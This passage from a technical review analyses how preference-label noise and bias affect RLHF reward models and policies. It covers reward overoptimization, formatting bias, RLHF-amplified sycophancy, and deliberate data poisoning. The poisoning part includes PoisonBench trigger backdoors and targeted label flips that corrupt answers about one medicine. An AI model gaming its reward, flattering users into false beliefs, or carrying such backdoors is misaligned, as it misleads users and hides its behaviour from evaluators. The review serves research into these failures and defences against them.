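The most likely explanation is the choice of opponent. Gao, Alon and Metzler compared each policy with its own starting point, but Nishimori and colleagues compared theirs with answers from another source, and their main results give no win rate for the starting policy. Their Llama model was already instruction-tuned and might have beaten many of the HH-RLHF replies without any preference training. If its win rate started at 78 percent, DPO added 6.5 points with unflipped labels and only 1.6 with 40 percent flips, so the flips removed three quarters of the gain.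 If it started at 60 percent, they removed only a fifth. A small gain is more plausible because training was short, at about 625 updates. Without the starting win rate, the flat curve is weak evidence that DPO tolerates flips.

### Overoptimization

In practice, training a policy often keeps raising the learned score after the true reward has peaked and started to fall, which researchers call overoptimization. This does not happen with best-of-N in the bell-curve model, where more selection always helps if the flip rate is below one half.

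A few large errors are enough to cause it. For example, 100 equally likely answers might have true rewards from 1 to 100. If the reward model orders 99 of them correctly but gives the worst answer the highest score, its pairwise accuracy is 98 percent.

| Answers drawn (N) | Chance that the worst answer is among them | Average true reward of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 78 |
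| 16 | 15% | 81 |
| 64 | 47% | 52 |
| 256 | 92% | 9 |

With 16 draws, the reward model is very useful. With 256, it nearly always selects the worst answer.

Random flips can produce such errors where labels are scarce. If only three labels cover an unusual kind of answer, the majority is wrong 3 percent of the time at a flip rate of 10 percent and 22 percent of the time at a flip rate of 30 percent. Common kinds of answer have enough labels for the flips to average out. The reward model can therefore look accurate on test pairs but still overrate a few unusual answers, which a policy produces more often as training continues. Pan and colleagues similarly describe reward models memorising wrong labels and policies exploiting the resulting blind spots.

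*AlpacaFarm* (2023) was among the earliest papers to combine overoptimization with label noise in experiments. It used language models as simulated annotators and compared training on their labels with training on human labels. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as policies scored higher on the learned reward. The simulated annotators reproduced this pattern only when their labels varied. The effect was strongest with both random label flips and 13 different annotators, but it also seemed to occur with flips alone.

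In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, either without errors or with 25 percent of the labels wrong. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy by best-of-N, with N up to 12,500, and by 3,000 steps of PPO. They used the noisy labels when reproducing the earlier curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see at the values of N they could feasibly run.

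Under PPO, policies trained against a single reward model sometimes wrote very long, repetitive answers. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, one policy repeated that the cloud was the future of technology until the text ended. With 25 percent label noise, preventing overoptimization with the KL penalty alone required a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward.

Coste and colleagues got better results by combining five reward models than by using one. They scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, a KL weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with almost no loss in performance. Averaging without the penalty was not enough under best-of-N with noisy labels, because one model's large mistake can still raise the average. For the 44-million-parameter reward models, combining scores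 improved the final best-of-N result by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

The KL penalty helped here, although it had failed in Gao, Alon and Metzler's study. It keeps the policy close to its starting point, which helps when the reward model's errors get worse further away. It cannot restore information that label flips have removed from ordinary pairs.

A larger reward model did not solve the problem. With 25 percent label noise and best-of-N sampling, penalising disagreement between reward models beat using a single one on 58 percent of prompts at 44 million parameters and on 74 percent at 1.3 billion. This may be because the larger models memorised more wrong labels during five passes over the data, and each memorised them differently. Even without noise, validation loss was a poor predictor of overoptimisation. The 44-million-parameter model with the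 highest loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

These models are small and old by current standards, but later work found similar results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15 percent label noise to the training data of 1.1-billion-parameter reward models. Every policy-training method it tested then reached a lower gold reward. The paper's own method, which discourages answers unlike those the reward model has seen, still did best. In a separate test with human judges, plain PPO had improved the policy after 79 steps, but by 158 steps the policy's quality had dropped severely while the learned score kept rising.

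Aouad and colleagues' study from September 2026 adds a rule for how far to optimise. In their model, where gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, no policy can gain more than

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the allowed KL divergence from the reference policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The bound is the same for exact labels and for labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. Beyond a divergence of roughly log(pM), more optimisation brings no further guaranteed gain and risks overoptimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by only 2.3.

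They also prove that noisy labels permit a gain of the same order. Their construction compares every answer in a chosen set with every other and ranks the answers by their share of wins, so label errors average out as the set grows. If random flips work like a loss of data, a flip rate of 40 percent, at which 25 labels are as informative as one clean label, would lower the safe divergence by about 3.2. This is an extrapolation, because their noise fell mainly on pairs of closely matched answers. They tested the rule by selecting or reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, without training a policy.

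These experiments show that label noise makes overoptimisation worse. They don't show how quickly the peak moves as the flip rate rises, because none of them raises the flip rate in small steps while also varying the amount of optimisation.

### Control tasks with a known reward

Simulated robots allow a cleaner test because the simulator computes the true reward, so no gold model has to stand in for people. B-Pref, a benchmark from 2021, made such tests systematic by using several artificial teachers. These teachers, which Gao, Alon and Metzler summarise, include one that flips labels with a fixed probability and one that draws them from the Bradley-Terry model. A third judges only the last part of each clip, a fourth refuses to choose when both clips are poor, and a fifth declares a tie when they are similar. Only the first produces random flips. Judging only the end of a clip causes errors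 that depend on the pair, while refusals and ties remove information without reversing any labels.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests randomly flipped labels in the offline setting, where a policy learns only from recorded movements. Its method first learns how actions lead to later states from recordings without rewards. It then uses preferences to find a short list of numbers that specifies the task, and adjusts what it learned earlier to fit. For each task, an artificial teacher labelled 2,000 pairs of clips according to their true rewards.

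On four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, performance declined gradually as the flip rate rose to 20 percent, but stayed above that of every competing method. On tasks with a two-legged walker, performance hardly changed until it dropped visibly at 20 percent. In a further test on the four-legged robot, as the flip rate approached 50 percent, performance fell for both this method and DPPO, an older method that learns a policy from preferences without a reward model, and the gap between them narrowed.

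The method needs few labels, which is consistent with performance falling only at high flip rates. In another test on the same robot, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10 percent. Under the earlier rule, 2,000 labels with 34 percent flipped carry as much information as 200 clean ones, so flips at that rate should reduce performance by a similar amount. At 45 percent, the 2,000 labels are equivalent to only about 20 clean ones. The true figures are probably somewhat worse, because the rule understates the harm from flips on clear-cut pairs and the two tests built their pairs differently.

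### Human labels that contradict the reward

Yang and colleagues also used human preferences for Adroit Pen, a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a target orientation. The labels contradicted the simulator's reward 60 percent of the time for one set of recordings, pen-human, and 55 percent of the time for the other, pen-cloned. They conclude that the labels are exceptionally noisy and that this noise limits their method's performance.

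Their method scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, and DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1. These scores make it hard to accept that people were trying to judge the simulator's reward and failing at random, because a 60 percent flip rate would then have trained the policies towards the worse movements. The four-legged robot's performance was already falling as the rate neared 50 percent.

The annotators may have judged the clips by regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Most preference learning assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they compare regret. Suppose the pen starts almost in position in one clip and the hand slowly loses it, while in another the pen starts far off and the hand turns it the right way. The first clip may collect more reward,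 but a person could reasonably prefer the second. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the regret model assigned a higher probability to a dataset of human preferences than the total-reward model did.

The 2022 paper also generated artificial preferences from each model and used the same model to learn a reward from them. Learning under the regret model gave better policies at every dataset size, with and without noise. This shows that regret-based labels can be informative, but not that the Pen annotators used regret.

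A policy can also score high when the labels contribute little. On Pen, Yang and colleagues added a term that rewards the policy for copying the recorded actions, and some of the recordings show people doing the task well. They chose other tasks for their main tests because policies trained offline on the collection that includes Pen can do well even with a wrong reward, by staying close to successful recordings. Imitation does not produce high scores for every method, though. LiRE, which learns a reward from ranked lists of clips, scored only 4.5 and 14.4.

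The contradiction rates may also be imprecise. If each set had 100 labels, a rate of 55 percent would be one standard error above chance and 60 percent would be two. Clips with nearly equal rewards would push the rates towards 50 percent even if the annotators were careful.

A direct test would be to train the same policies on randomised labels, and then on the human labels with every choice reversed. If the scores barely changed, imitation would explain them. If reversing the labels greatly lowered the scores, the human labels must contain useful information about the task, even though most of them contradict its reward.

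## Errors that depend on the pair being judged

Random flips are equally likely to affect any preference pair, but annotators' mistakes tend to cluster on certain pairs. A tired annotator is more likely to confuse two similar summaries than to prefer gibberish to a good answer, and one who likes bullet points may choose the worse answer whenever it has them. The harm depends on which pairs are mislabeled, and the overall flip rate doesn't show this.

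### Close calls, favoured features and annotators' habits

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe label errors with a function that gives each pair its own flip probability. If the function is constant, the flips are random. Otherwise, labels are more likely to be flipped for some kinds of pair than for others.

Errors are more common when the two answers are closer in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of an error rises towards one half, but never exceeds it, as the reward gap shrinks, so the better answer still wins most of its comparisons.

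Errors tied to a feature, such as length or formatting, can push the flip rate above one half for some pairs. Suppose the better answer's true reward is 0.5 higher than the other's, but annotators judge as if the longer answer had an extra reward of 1. Without this bonus, they would mislabel 38 percent of these pairs. The bonus lowers that rate to 18 percent when the better answer is longer and raises it to 62 percent when the worse answer is longer. If the two cases are equally common, the overall error rate rises only from 38 to 40 percent, but most labels are wrong in the half of the pairs where the worse answer is longer.

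Display position matters less if the order is random. An annotator who, on 20 percent of pairs, picks the left-hand answer without reading is wrong on half of those, which adds a 10 percent flip rate to every kind of pair. If the developer always shows a newer model's answer on the left, the same habit favours the newer model, and the added errors all fall on pairs where the older model's answer is better.

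Errors can also depend on who is labelling. If pairs go to annotators at random, a careless annotator's mistakes spread over all kinds of pairs, but if one person labels all the medical questions, that person's errors are concentrated in medicine. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes shifts in an annotator's state as a separate source of bias, which a reward model can learn and policy training can amplify.

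### Why the overall flip rate is not enough

Suppose 10 percent of all labels are flipped and all the flips fall within 15 percent of the pairs. Two thirds of the labels on those pairs are then flipped, so the remaining signal there is −1/3, compared with 0.8 for the whole dataset. A learner flexible enough to tell these pairs from the rest will learn them backwards but still order the other 85 percent correctly.

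The table compares this case with randomly flipping 10 percent of the labels, for a learner that decides each kind of pair by majority vote. The correct answers are clear-cut, so only flips cause errors.

| Labels per kind of pair | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, concentrated flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 85% |

With one label for each kind, the two datasets give the same accuracy. More labels remove the damage from random flips, but they make the learner more consistently wrong on the affected 15 percent.

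Flipping slightly more than half of the labels on one kind of pair is enough to reverse it. An overall flip rate of 10 percent can therefore reverse almost 20 percent of the pairs, and a rate of 25 percent can reverse almost half. A sufficiently flexible learner with plenty of data can drop to chance accuracy at a flip rate of about 25 percent, rather than 50 percent.

Test labels from the same annotators hide the problem. If those labels contain the same errors, the model that learned 15 percent of pairs backwards matches 95 percent of the test labels, while a perfect model matches only 90 percent. A developer choosing between the two by test accuracy would pick the worse model.

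The damage also depends on whether the learner can tell the affected pairs from the others. If nothing in the text separates them, the learner treats all the pairs alike, and the low overall error rate limits the damage. Length, formatting and tone are easy to detect, so errors tied to them are easy to learn.

### Does the type of noise matter?

Gao, Alon and Metzler concluded that the flip rate determines how well a policy performs, whatever the source of the errors. The table shows local flip rates for pairs with a small, medium or large gap in gold reward, calculated from their published settings for the summarisation task at an overall flip rate of 20 percent.

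| Source of errors | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Bradley-Terry sampling | 47% | 25% | 1% |
| Gaussian noise | 48% | 32% | 3% |

The three sources produce errors on very different pairs, but under all of them the better answer is still more likely to win, so the error rate on each pair is below one half.

Gao, Alon and Metzler use Gaussian noise to represent an imperfect reward model, but this noise resembles only some imperfections. Their noise source draws a new error for each answer, while a reward model that overrates long answers overrates nearly all of them. Adding a fourth source with a fixed bonus for length would have tested whether the type of noise matters once the error rate for some pairs exceeds one half. The paper leaves other types of noise, and mixtures of them, to future work.

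The benefit of filtering out close pairs might not carry over either. A developer without the gold reward might measure confidence with a model trained on biased labels, and that model could be very confident about incorrect labels.

### Wu's targeted swaps

Wu tested errors on close and clear pairs directly by reversing about 48,000 labels in HH-RLHF, or 30 percent of them. An "easy swap" reversed the labels on the pairs with the highest margins, and a "hard swap" reversed those on the pairs with the lowest. The table shows how each swap changed the smaller reward model's ordering of the test pairs.

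| Labels reversed | Test pairs ordered differently from the clean model |
|---|---|
| Random 30% | 20% |
| 30% with the highest margins | 23% |
| 30% with the lowest margins | 40% |
| Random 50% | 44% |

The hard swap nearly destroyed the signal in both the smaller and the larger reward model, while the easy swap left it largely intact. Wu concludes that corrupting ambiguous pairs does far more damage than the same amount of corruption on clear ones, and that people are most likely to miss a swapped choice when the pair is ambiguous. The evidence for the second conclusion is indirect because it comes from AI judges, which were more likely to accept a false account of their own choice when their original preference was weak.

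The result is hard to reconcile with the argument about local flip rates. If a margin near zero means that the answers are about equally good, the original labels on such pairs are close to random, and they remain close to random when reversed. Wang and colleagues' check of HH-RLHF supports this. Where the average margin was near zero, GPT-4 agreed with only 54 percent of the labels, so reversing all of them would lower the agreement only to 46 percent.

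The mild effect of the easy swap is just as surprising. Suppose a reward model has a single feature, the differences in that feature between answers follow a bell curve, and preferences are weak. The 30 percent of pairs with the largest differences then supply 78 percent of the gradient in the first training step, and the 30 percent with the smallest supply 1.5 percent. Reversing the labels on the large-difference pairs should therefore make the model prefer the worse answers, while reversing them on the small-difference pairs should barely affect it. A more flexible model might learn only the clear pairs backwards, but that would also greatly reduce accuracy.

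The way Wu measured the margins could explain the discrepancy, but the appendix describes the two conditions only as the 30 percent of pairs with the highest and lowest margins. It doesn't state which model supplied the margins, or whether "lowest" means nearest to zero or most negative. If the margin is the score of the answer marked better minus the score of the other, the most negative pairs are those where the model contradicts the label. Reversing them would make the labels agree with the model, which should do even less harm. The results would make sense if the sorting had run the other way and the "lowest" pairs were those the model ordered correctly with the most confidence, but nothing in the paper shows that this happened.

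Wu offers a different explanation, that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal. That is true of correctly labelled pairs, but a reversed label on a clear pair produces the strongest signal of all, so this doesn't explain why reversing the labels on clear pairs had so little effect.

A third possibility is that the scoring model was weak or barely trained, and gave low margins to pairs of answers that people could easily tell apart. The labels on those pairs would then contain much of what the model still had to learn, and reversing them would teach it the opposite. Reporting how often the reversed labels had originally agreed with the scoring model, and checking a sample by hand, would help decide between these explanations.

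### Similar clips and uncertain models

Li and colleagues distinguished pairs that really are alike from pairs that a model can't yet tell apart. They trained policies for three simulated robots, using a scripted teacher that labelled pairs of clips correctly according to the true reward, and flipped 10 to 40 percent of these labels in several ways. One method made a flip more likely the more similar the two clips were. Another flipped the labels of the pairs whose scores from the reward model were closest at that point in training.

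The table gives the average final return over five runs, with higher numbers better.

| Robot and flip rate | Random flips | Flips on similar clips | Flips where the model is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 30% | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| Walker, 40% | 120 | 360 | 113 |
| HalfCheetah, 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| HalfCheetah, 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 313 | 214 | 195 |
| Quadruped, 40% | 102 | 89 | 120 |

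On HalfCheetah, flipping the labels on pairs the model was unsure about did far more damage than flipping labels at random, and at 40 percent the robot learned practically nothing. This resembles Wu's hard swap and fits the third explanation. Before flipping, the teacher's labels were always right, so a narrow predicted margin meant only that the model had not yet learned the difference. The flips then made every label that could have taught it that difference wrong.

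The pattern did not hold on Walker at 30 percent, where these flips did less harm than random ones, though the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. The training method, RIME, also complicates the comparison because it tries to find and correct wrong labels by looking for ones that contradict its reward model. A wrong label on a pair the model is unsure about hardly contradicts it, so part of the damage on HalfCheetah may come from RIME failing to detect these flips. In most of the settings compared on HalfCheetah, RIME was not the best of the four methods, even though the other three had no defence against noise.

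On HalfCheetah, flipping labels on similar clips did less harm than flipping them on uncertain pairs, and such flips can be nearly harmless. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to label pairs for CartPole, where the policy must keep a pole upright. The model mislabelled 45.8 percent of pairs, but the policy still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under random flips at the same rate. Most of the errors were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label adds little false information.

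A larger, 32-billion-parameter teacher mislabelled only 7 percent of pairs, and its policy reached a return of −158. Random flips at the same rate gave −22, so the teacher's errors did more harm. However, this result came from a single run, and both returns were far from the complete failure at −2,237. Mistakes on similar pairs are probably still less harmful than the same number of random flips, as long as the pairs are similar in what matters for the task. In a football task, the ball was sometimes almost hidden behind the goal, so two images could look alike but differ in the detail that mattered.

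### When uneven errors average out

Nishimori and colleagues prove a lemma that seems to make some uneven errors equivalent to random flips. They list each pair as a first and a second answer and let the error rate depend on which one is truly better. If the first answer is better in a share π of pairs, annotators mislabel those pairs at a rate ε₁ and the rest at a rate ε₂, with both rates below one half. The lemma equates the training loss with the loss under random flips at the rate

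πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂

The proof uses a symmetry of preference data. Swapping the two answers and reversing the label changes neither the statement "A beats B" nor the loss, for any model that compares answers by the difference between their scores. Swapping a random half of the pairs in this way therefore doesn't affect training. After the swap, the better answer is equally likely to be listed first or second, and the error rate is the same in both cases. In the paper's example, the first answer is better 80 percent of the time, and annotators label those pairs correctly but mislabel half of the pairs in which the second is better. The equivalent flip rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

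Position bias averages out to a single flip rate when the order of the answers is unrelated to their content. If annotators mislabel 10 percent of pairs when the left-hand answer is better and 30 percent when the right-hand one is, random ordering gives every kind of pair a flip rate of 20 percent.

The paper motivates the lemma with a harder case, in which an annotator always prefers one model's answers regardless of quality. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 prompts, A's answer is better on 800 of them, and the annotator always chooses A. The error rate is zero when A's answer is better and 100 percent when B's is, so the formula gives an average of 20 percent. The table compares these labels with labels flipped at random 20 percent of the time.

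| Pairs | Correct labels, random flips | Correct labels, annotator who always chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 800 where A is better | 640 | 800 |
| 200 where B is better | 160 | 0 |

The two datasets contain the same number of wrong labels, but a learner would learn different things from them. B's better answers still win most of their comparisons when labels are flipped at random, but never win when the annotator is biased towards A. A learner that recognises A's style can therefore fit every label in the biased dataset by rewarding that style. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help, because the annotator still chooses A's.

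The lemma doesn't allow an error rate of 100 percent, so it doesn't cover this example. It also relies on a less obvious premise, that the position of the better answer doesn't depend on the kind of pair. Without that premise, the random swap makes the error rate equal on average for answers listed first and second, but not the same for every pair. If A is always listed first, the premise fails even when both error rates are below one half, although the majority label on each pair is then still correct.

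Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes errors don't depend on the pair being judged, which they say is unrealistic when, for example, the two answers are similar. Their language-model experiments used only random flips, so they don't test the biased annotator either.

### A few hundred pairs about formatting

Formatting gives annotators an easy reason to prefer an answer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured this with pairs of answers that differed in only one formatting element, using 200 pairs per element. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time, the version with emojis 87 percent and the version with a list 76 percent. An indifferent judge would prefer each of these versions 50 percent of the time.

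The evidence on human judges is less direct. In votes from the Chatbot Arena website, 7.6 percent of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5 percent of rejected ones. Voters may be biased toward bold text, but stronger models may also use more of it.

A preference for bold text is an error when formatting outweighs content, and the researchers found cases in which GPT-4 preferred a worse answer because of its formatting. When the answers are otherwise equal, the preference isn't an error and may even reflect what readers want.

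They then tested how little data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They removed every example containing the chosen format from a filtered version of UltraFeedback and added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version was marked as better. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one pass over this data. The table shows how often the model preferred the formatted version of otherwise identical answers.

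| Added pairs as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

A few hundred pairs were enough to create a strong preference for lists. But the researchers had first removed all other examples containing lists, and the added pairs all favoured the answer with the list, so close to 100 percent of the labels on such pairs were biased. An ordinary dataset would contain thousands of other pairs with lists, some with the list in the worse answer, and the same few hundred additions would probably have much less effect.

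Policies trained with these reward models used more of the favoured formatting. Even with the reward model that had no added pairs, DPO training made the policy use more bold text and lists than it did at the start. The effect was stronger when the policy generated new answers during training and the reward model labelled them. After one round on 20,000 pairs, such a policy showed about as much bias as one trained on 60,000 pairs collected in advance, and further rounds increased the bias. Adding bold text is easier than improving an argument, so a policy is likely to start raising its score that way early in training.

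### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a bias in the labels could cause it. The relevant pairs contain one answer that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' choices, the learned reward is higher on average for the agreeing answers exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them are positive.

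The covariance identity used earlier for the true reward then gives the effect on the policy, with agreement in place of reward:

change in the rate of agreement = covariance of agreement and w

Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and annotators choose the agreeing answer over a correction 60 percent of the time, so the local flip rate is 60 percent. If all agreeing answers have the same learned reward and all corrections have the same lower one, the gap between the two rewards is 0.41. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the trained policy agrees 27 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, which allows stronger optimisation, it agrees 94 percent of the time, far more often than the annotators chose the agreeing answer.

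If the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little to amplify. Even when most votes favour agreement, training may not increase sycophancy, because the condition concerns average log-odds. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60 percent of the time against each of nine corrections but only 1 percent of the time against a tenth, excellent one. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. Conversely, corrections can score higher on average while a few agreeing answers score extremely high, in which case strong optimisation favours agreement.

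Shapira and colleagues tested part of this account on factual questions after adding a user's wrong belief to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

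The experiment shows that a gap in reward predicts how the policy will change, but not that biased labels caused the gap. A reward model that can't identify the correct answer may favour a confident falsehood even without biased labels, so the 30 to 40 percent is not an error rate for annotators. The strongest evidence for a bias in the labels is an earlier analysis, cited in the paper, which found that people preferred answers matching the user's views even when truthfulness and other qualities were controlled for.

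They also suggest, without testing it, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may hold the false belief. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF this way.

Replacing people with AI judges may not remove the problem. Wu asked AI judges to choose between two answers, then told them the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of switching was 91.4 percent. The pressure came from the person requesting the label, not from a user in the conversation being judged, but the result shows how easily the wording of a request can change an AI judge's verdict.

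### Why more data does not cure a shared bias

When annotators share a bias, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of their average choice. If they choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, 100 labels give estimated log-odds of 0.41, plus or minus 0.20. With 10,000 labels, the uncertainty falls to 0.02, but the estimate still has the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons in their theory, and the bias remains.

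Adding labels from people who don't share the bias helps because it lowers the flip rate on the affected pairs. If one group mislabels 60 percent of a certain kind of pair and an equally large second group mislabels 20 percent, the combined rate is 40 percent. Since that is below one half, more data from the same mix of labelers would help.

Deleting the affected pairs is simpler but can make the reward model less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists, they lost 57 percent of their data. The reward model no longer favoured either format, but its accuracy fell from 71.4 to 64.4 percent on RewardBench's difficult chat questions and from 83.1 to 75.5 percent on the benchmark's safety questions.

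They got better results by keeping the data and training a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. Their sum had to predict the labels, while a penalty discouraged the quality score from rising with the number of bold words or list items. The preference for bold text fell from 89 to 50.5 percent and the preference for lists from 92.5 to 53 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty for sycophancy, subtracted from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief.

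Both corrections work only if someone has identified the bias and can measure it. Bold words are easy to count, but agreement is harder to recognise, because a user may only imply a belief and an answer may endorse it by omission. A policy trained against an imperfect detector could also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

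## Labels corrupted on purpose

Biased annotators unintentionally concentrate their errors on certain kinds of pair. An attacker can do the same deliberately, so a guarantee against attack has to hold for the worst possible choice of pairs. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with an attacker who sees all N preference pairs and may change up to a share ε of them in any way, by reversing labels or altering the answers themselves. If the attacker can only reverse labels, ε is the flip rate.

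### General and narrow damage

An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything, or to change its behaviour on one subject and leave the rest intact. Changing one subject can take very few flipped labels, while making the model worse at everything takes many, because they have to outweigh the correct labels on most kinds of pair.

Suppose 1,000 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 concern a certain medicine. Flipping 600 of their labels raises the overall flip rate by only 0.6 percentage points, but the local flip rate is 60 percent, so most labels about the medicine are wrong. The remaining signal is 0.988 for the whole dataset and −0.2 for the medicine. If the 600 flips were random, only about six would concern the medicine, far too few to outweigh the other 994 labels. The limit of one half applies to each kind of pair separately, so staying below it overall does not protect the labels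 about the medicine.

Existing errors in the data reduce the number of labels an attacker has to reverse. If 250 of the 1,000 labels were already wrong, reversing 251 of the correct ones, about a quarter of a percent of the dataset, would make wrong labels the majority. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker can corrupt the same share of the new pairs. The attack would barely change overall test accuracy.

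The example assumes that the model learns about the medicine only from these pairs. A model that has learned from the other 99,000 pairs to prefer accurate dosages may resist some of the wrong labels. How much it resists depends on how closely its internal representation links this medicine to others.

### Limits for any learner

When labels are flipped at random at a rate below one half, more data can bring the error as close to zero as one likes. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that worst-case corruption leaves an error that no amount of data removes. In their model, an adversary gains control of each training example independently with probability η and can replace it with anything. For almost any learning problem, no method can then guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is about 11 percent when η is 10 percent.

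The proof uses two possible truths that differ on only one kind of pair, which makes up a share s of the clean data. After corruption, clean pairs of this kind make up (1 − η)s of the data. The adversary fills the remaining share η with pairs of the same kind and the opposite label. If η equals (1 − η)s, both labels are equally common, and the data look the same whichever truth holds. The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of s, which equals η/(1 − η).

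An adversary who can choose which pairs to change does about twice as much damage as one who cannot. If one kind of pair makes up 20 percent of the data, flipping half of its labels means changing 10 percent of the dataset and leaves the learner with no evidence about that kind of pair.

Mandal and colleagues prove how well a learner can do despite such corruption. They consider offline learning from pairs of recorded action sequences and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method alternates between keeping the share 1 − ε of the pairs that the current reward weights predict best and refitting the weights to those pairs. A separate corruption-resistant method then finds a policy for the estimated reward.

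The guarantee limits how far this policy can fall short of a target policy, and the limit depends on what the data cover. If they cover every combination of features well, the limit grows almost in proportion to ε. Under two weaker conditions, which concern only the target policy's behaviour, it grows like √ε or ε^¼. Reducing the corruption from 1 percent to 0.01 percent therefore shrinks the limit about fortyfold in the best case, tenfold in the middle one and threefold in the worst.

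These guarantees describe a gradual decline with no sudden failure, but they are too loose to predict actual performance. With one decision per sequence, 100 features and all unspecified constants set to 1, the √ε bound at 1 percent corruption is 100, although no two policies in that setting could differ by more than 20. The bound for full coverage also divides by a measure of how much the data vary in the least-covered direction. A feature that differs in only 1 percent of pairs makes this measure very small, so the theory guarantees little in the medicine example either.

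### What small budgets achieved in experiments

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They altered a small share of the preference data so that a model would misbehave only when a fixed phrase, called a trigger, appeared in the prompt. A trigger works like a rare feature for which all the evidence is corrupt, because no honest pairs contain it.

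In one task, 3 percent of HH-RLHF was altered to make the model mention a chosen brand or political topic. Averaged over four such targets, the share of answers that did so rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. In another task, 5 percent of UltraFeedback was altered to lower one quality of the answers, such as helpfulness or honesty. As scored by a reward model, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty fell by only 0.2 to 12. Without the trigger meant to set off the behavior, most models stayed within about 2 points of a cleanly trained one, so a test that lacked the trigger would reveal little.

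Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, mentions increased by an average of 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Two Yi-1.5 models, with 6 and 9 billion parameters, were almost unaffected.

Fu and colleagues also varied the altered share from 0.01 to 5 percent. They describe the result as log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises in a straight line with the altered share r. For the brand Tesla and the model Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is log f = 143r − 7.41, which gives these frequencies:

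| Share of data altered | Frequency of mentions on the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Each additional half percentage point of altered data doubles the frequency. The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of altered data can change behaviour substantially, but at this rate 0.1 percent would have almost no effect and 5 percent would have a very large one.

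The fits are also rough. For Qwen-1.5-14B and the same brand, the line predicts a frequency of 6 percent when 3 percent of the data is altered, whereas the main experiment found an increase of 65 points. At 5 percent altered, the line predicts an impossible frequency of 140 percent. A footnote describes both axes of the graph as logarithmic, but a straight line on such a graph would be a power law, which is not the relationship that was fitted. The experiments do show that altering a few percent of the data can have a large effect, but the equations are a poor guide to exactly how much must be altered.

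The altered behaviour also spread to triggers that were not in the training data. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for prompts marked with a year that appeared only in clean pairs, and 27 for the two years that appeared in altered pairs. It was 28 and 32 for the next two years, which appeared in no training pair. Finding every trigger in a dataset would therefore not reveal every prompt that sets off the behaviour.

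### DPO compared with reward-model pipelines

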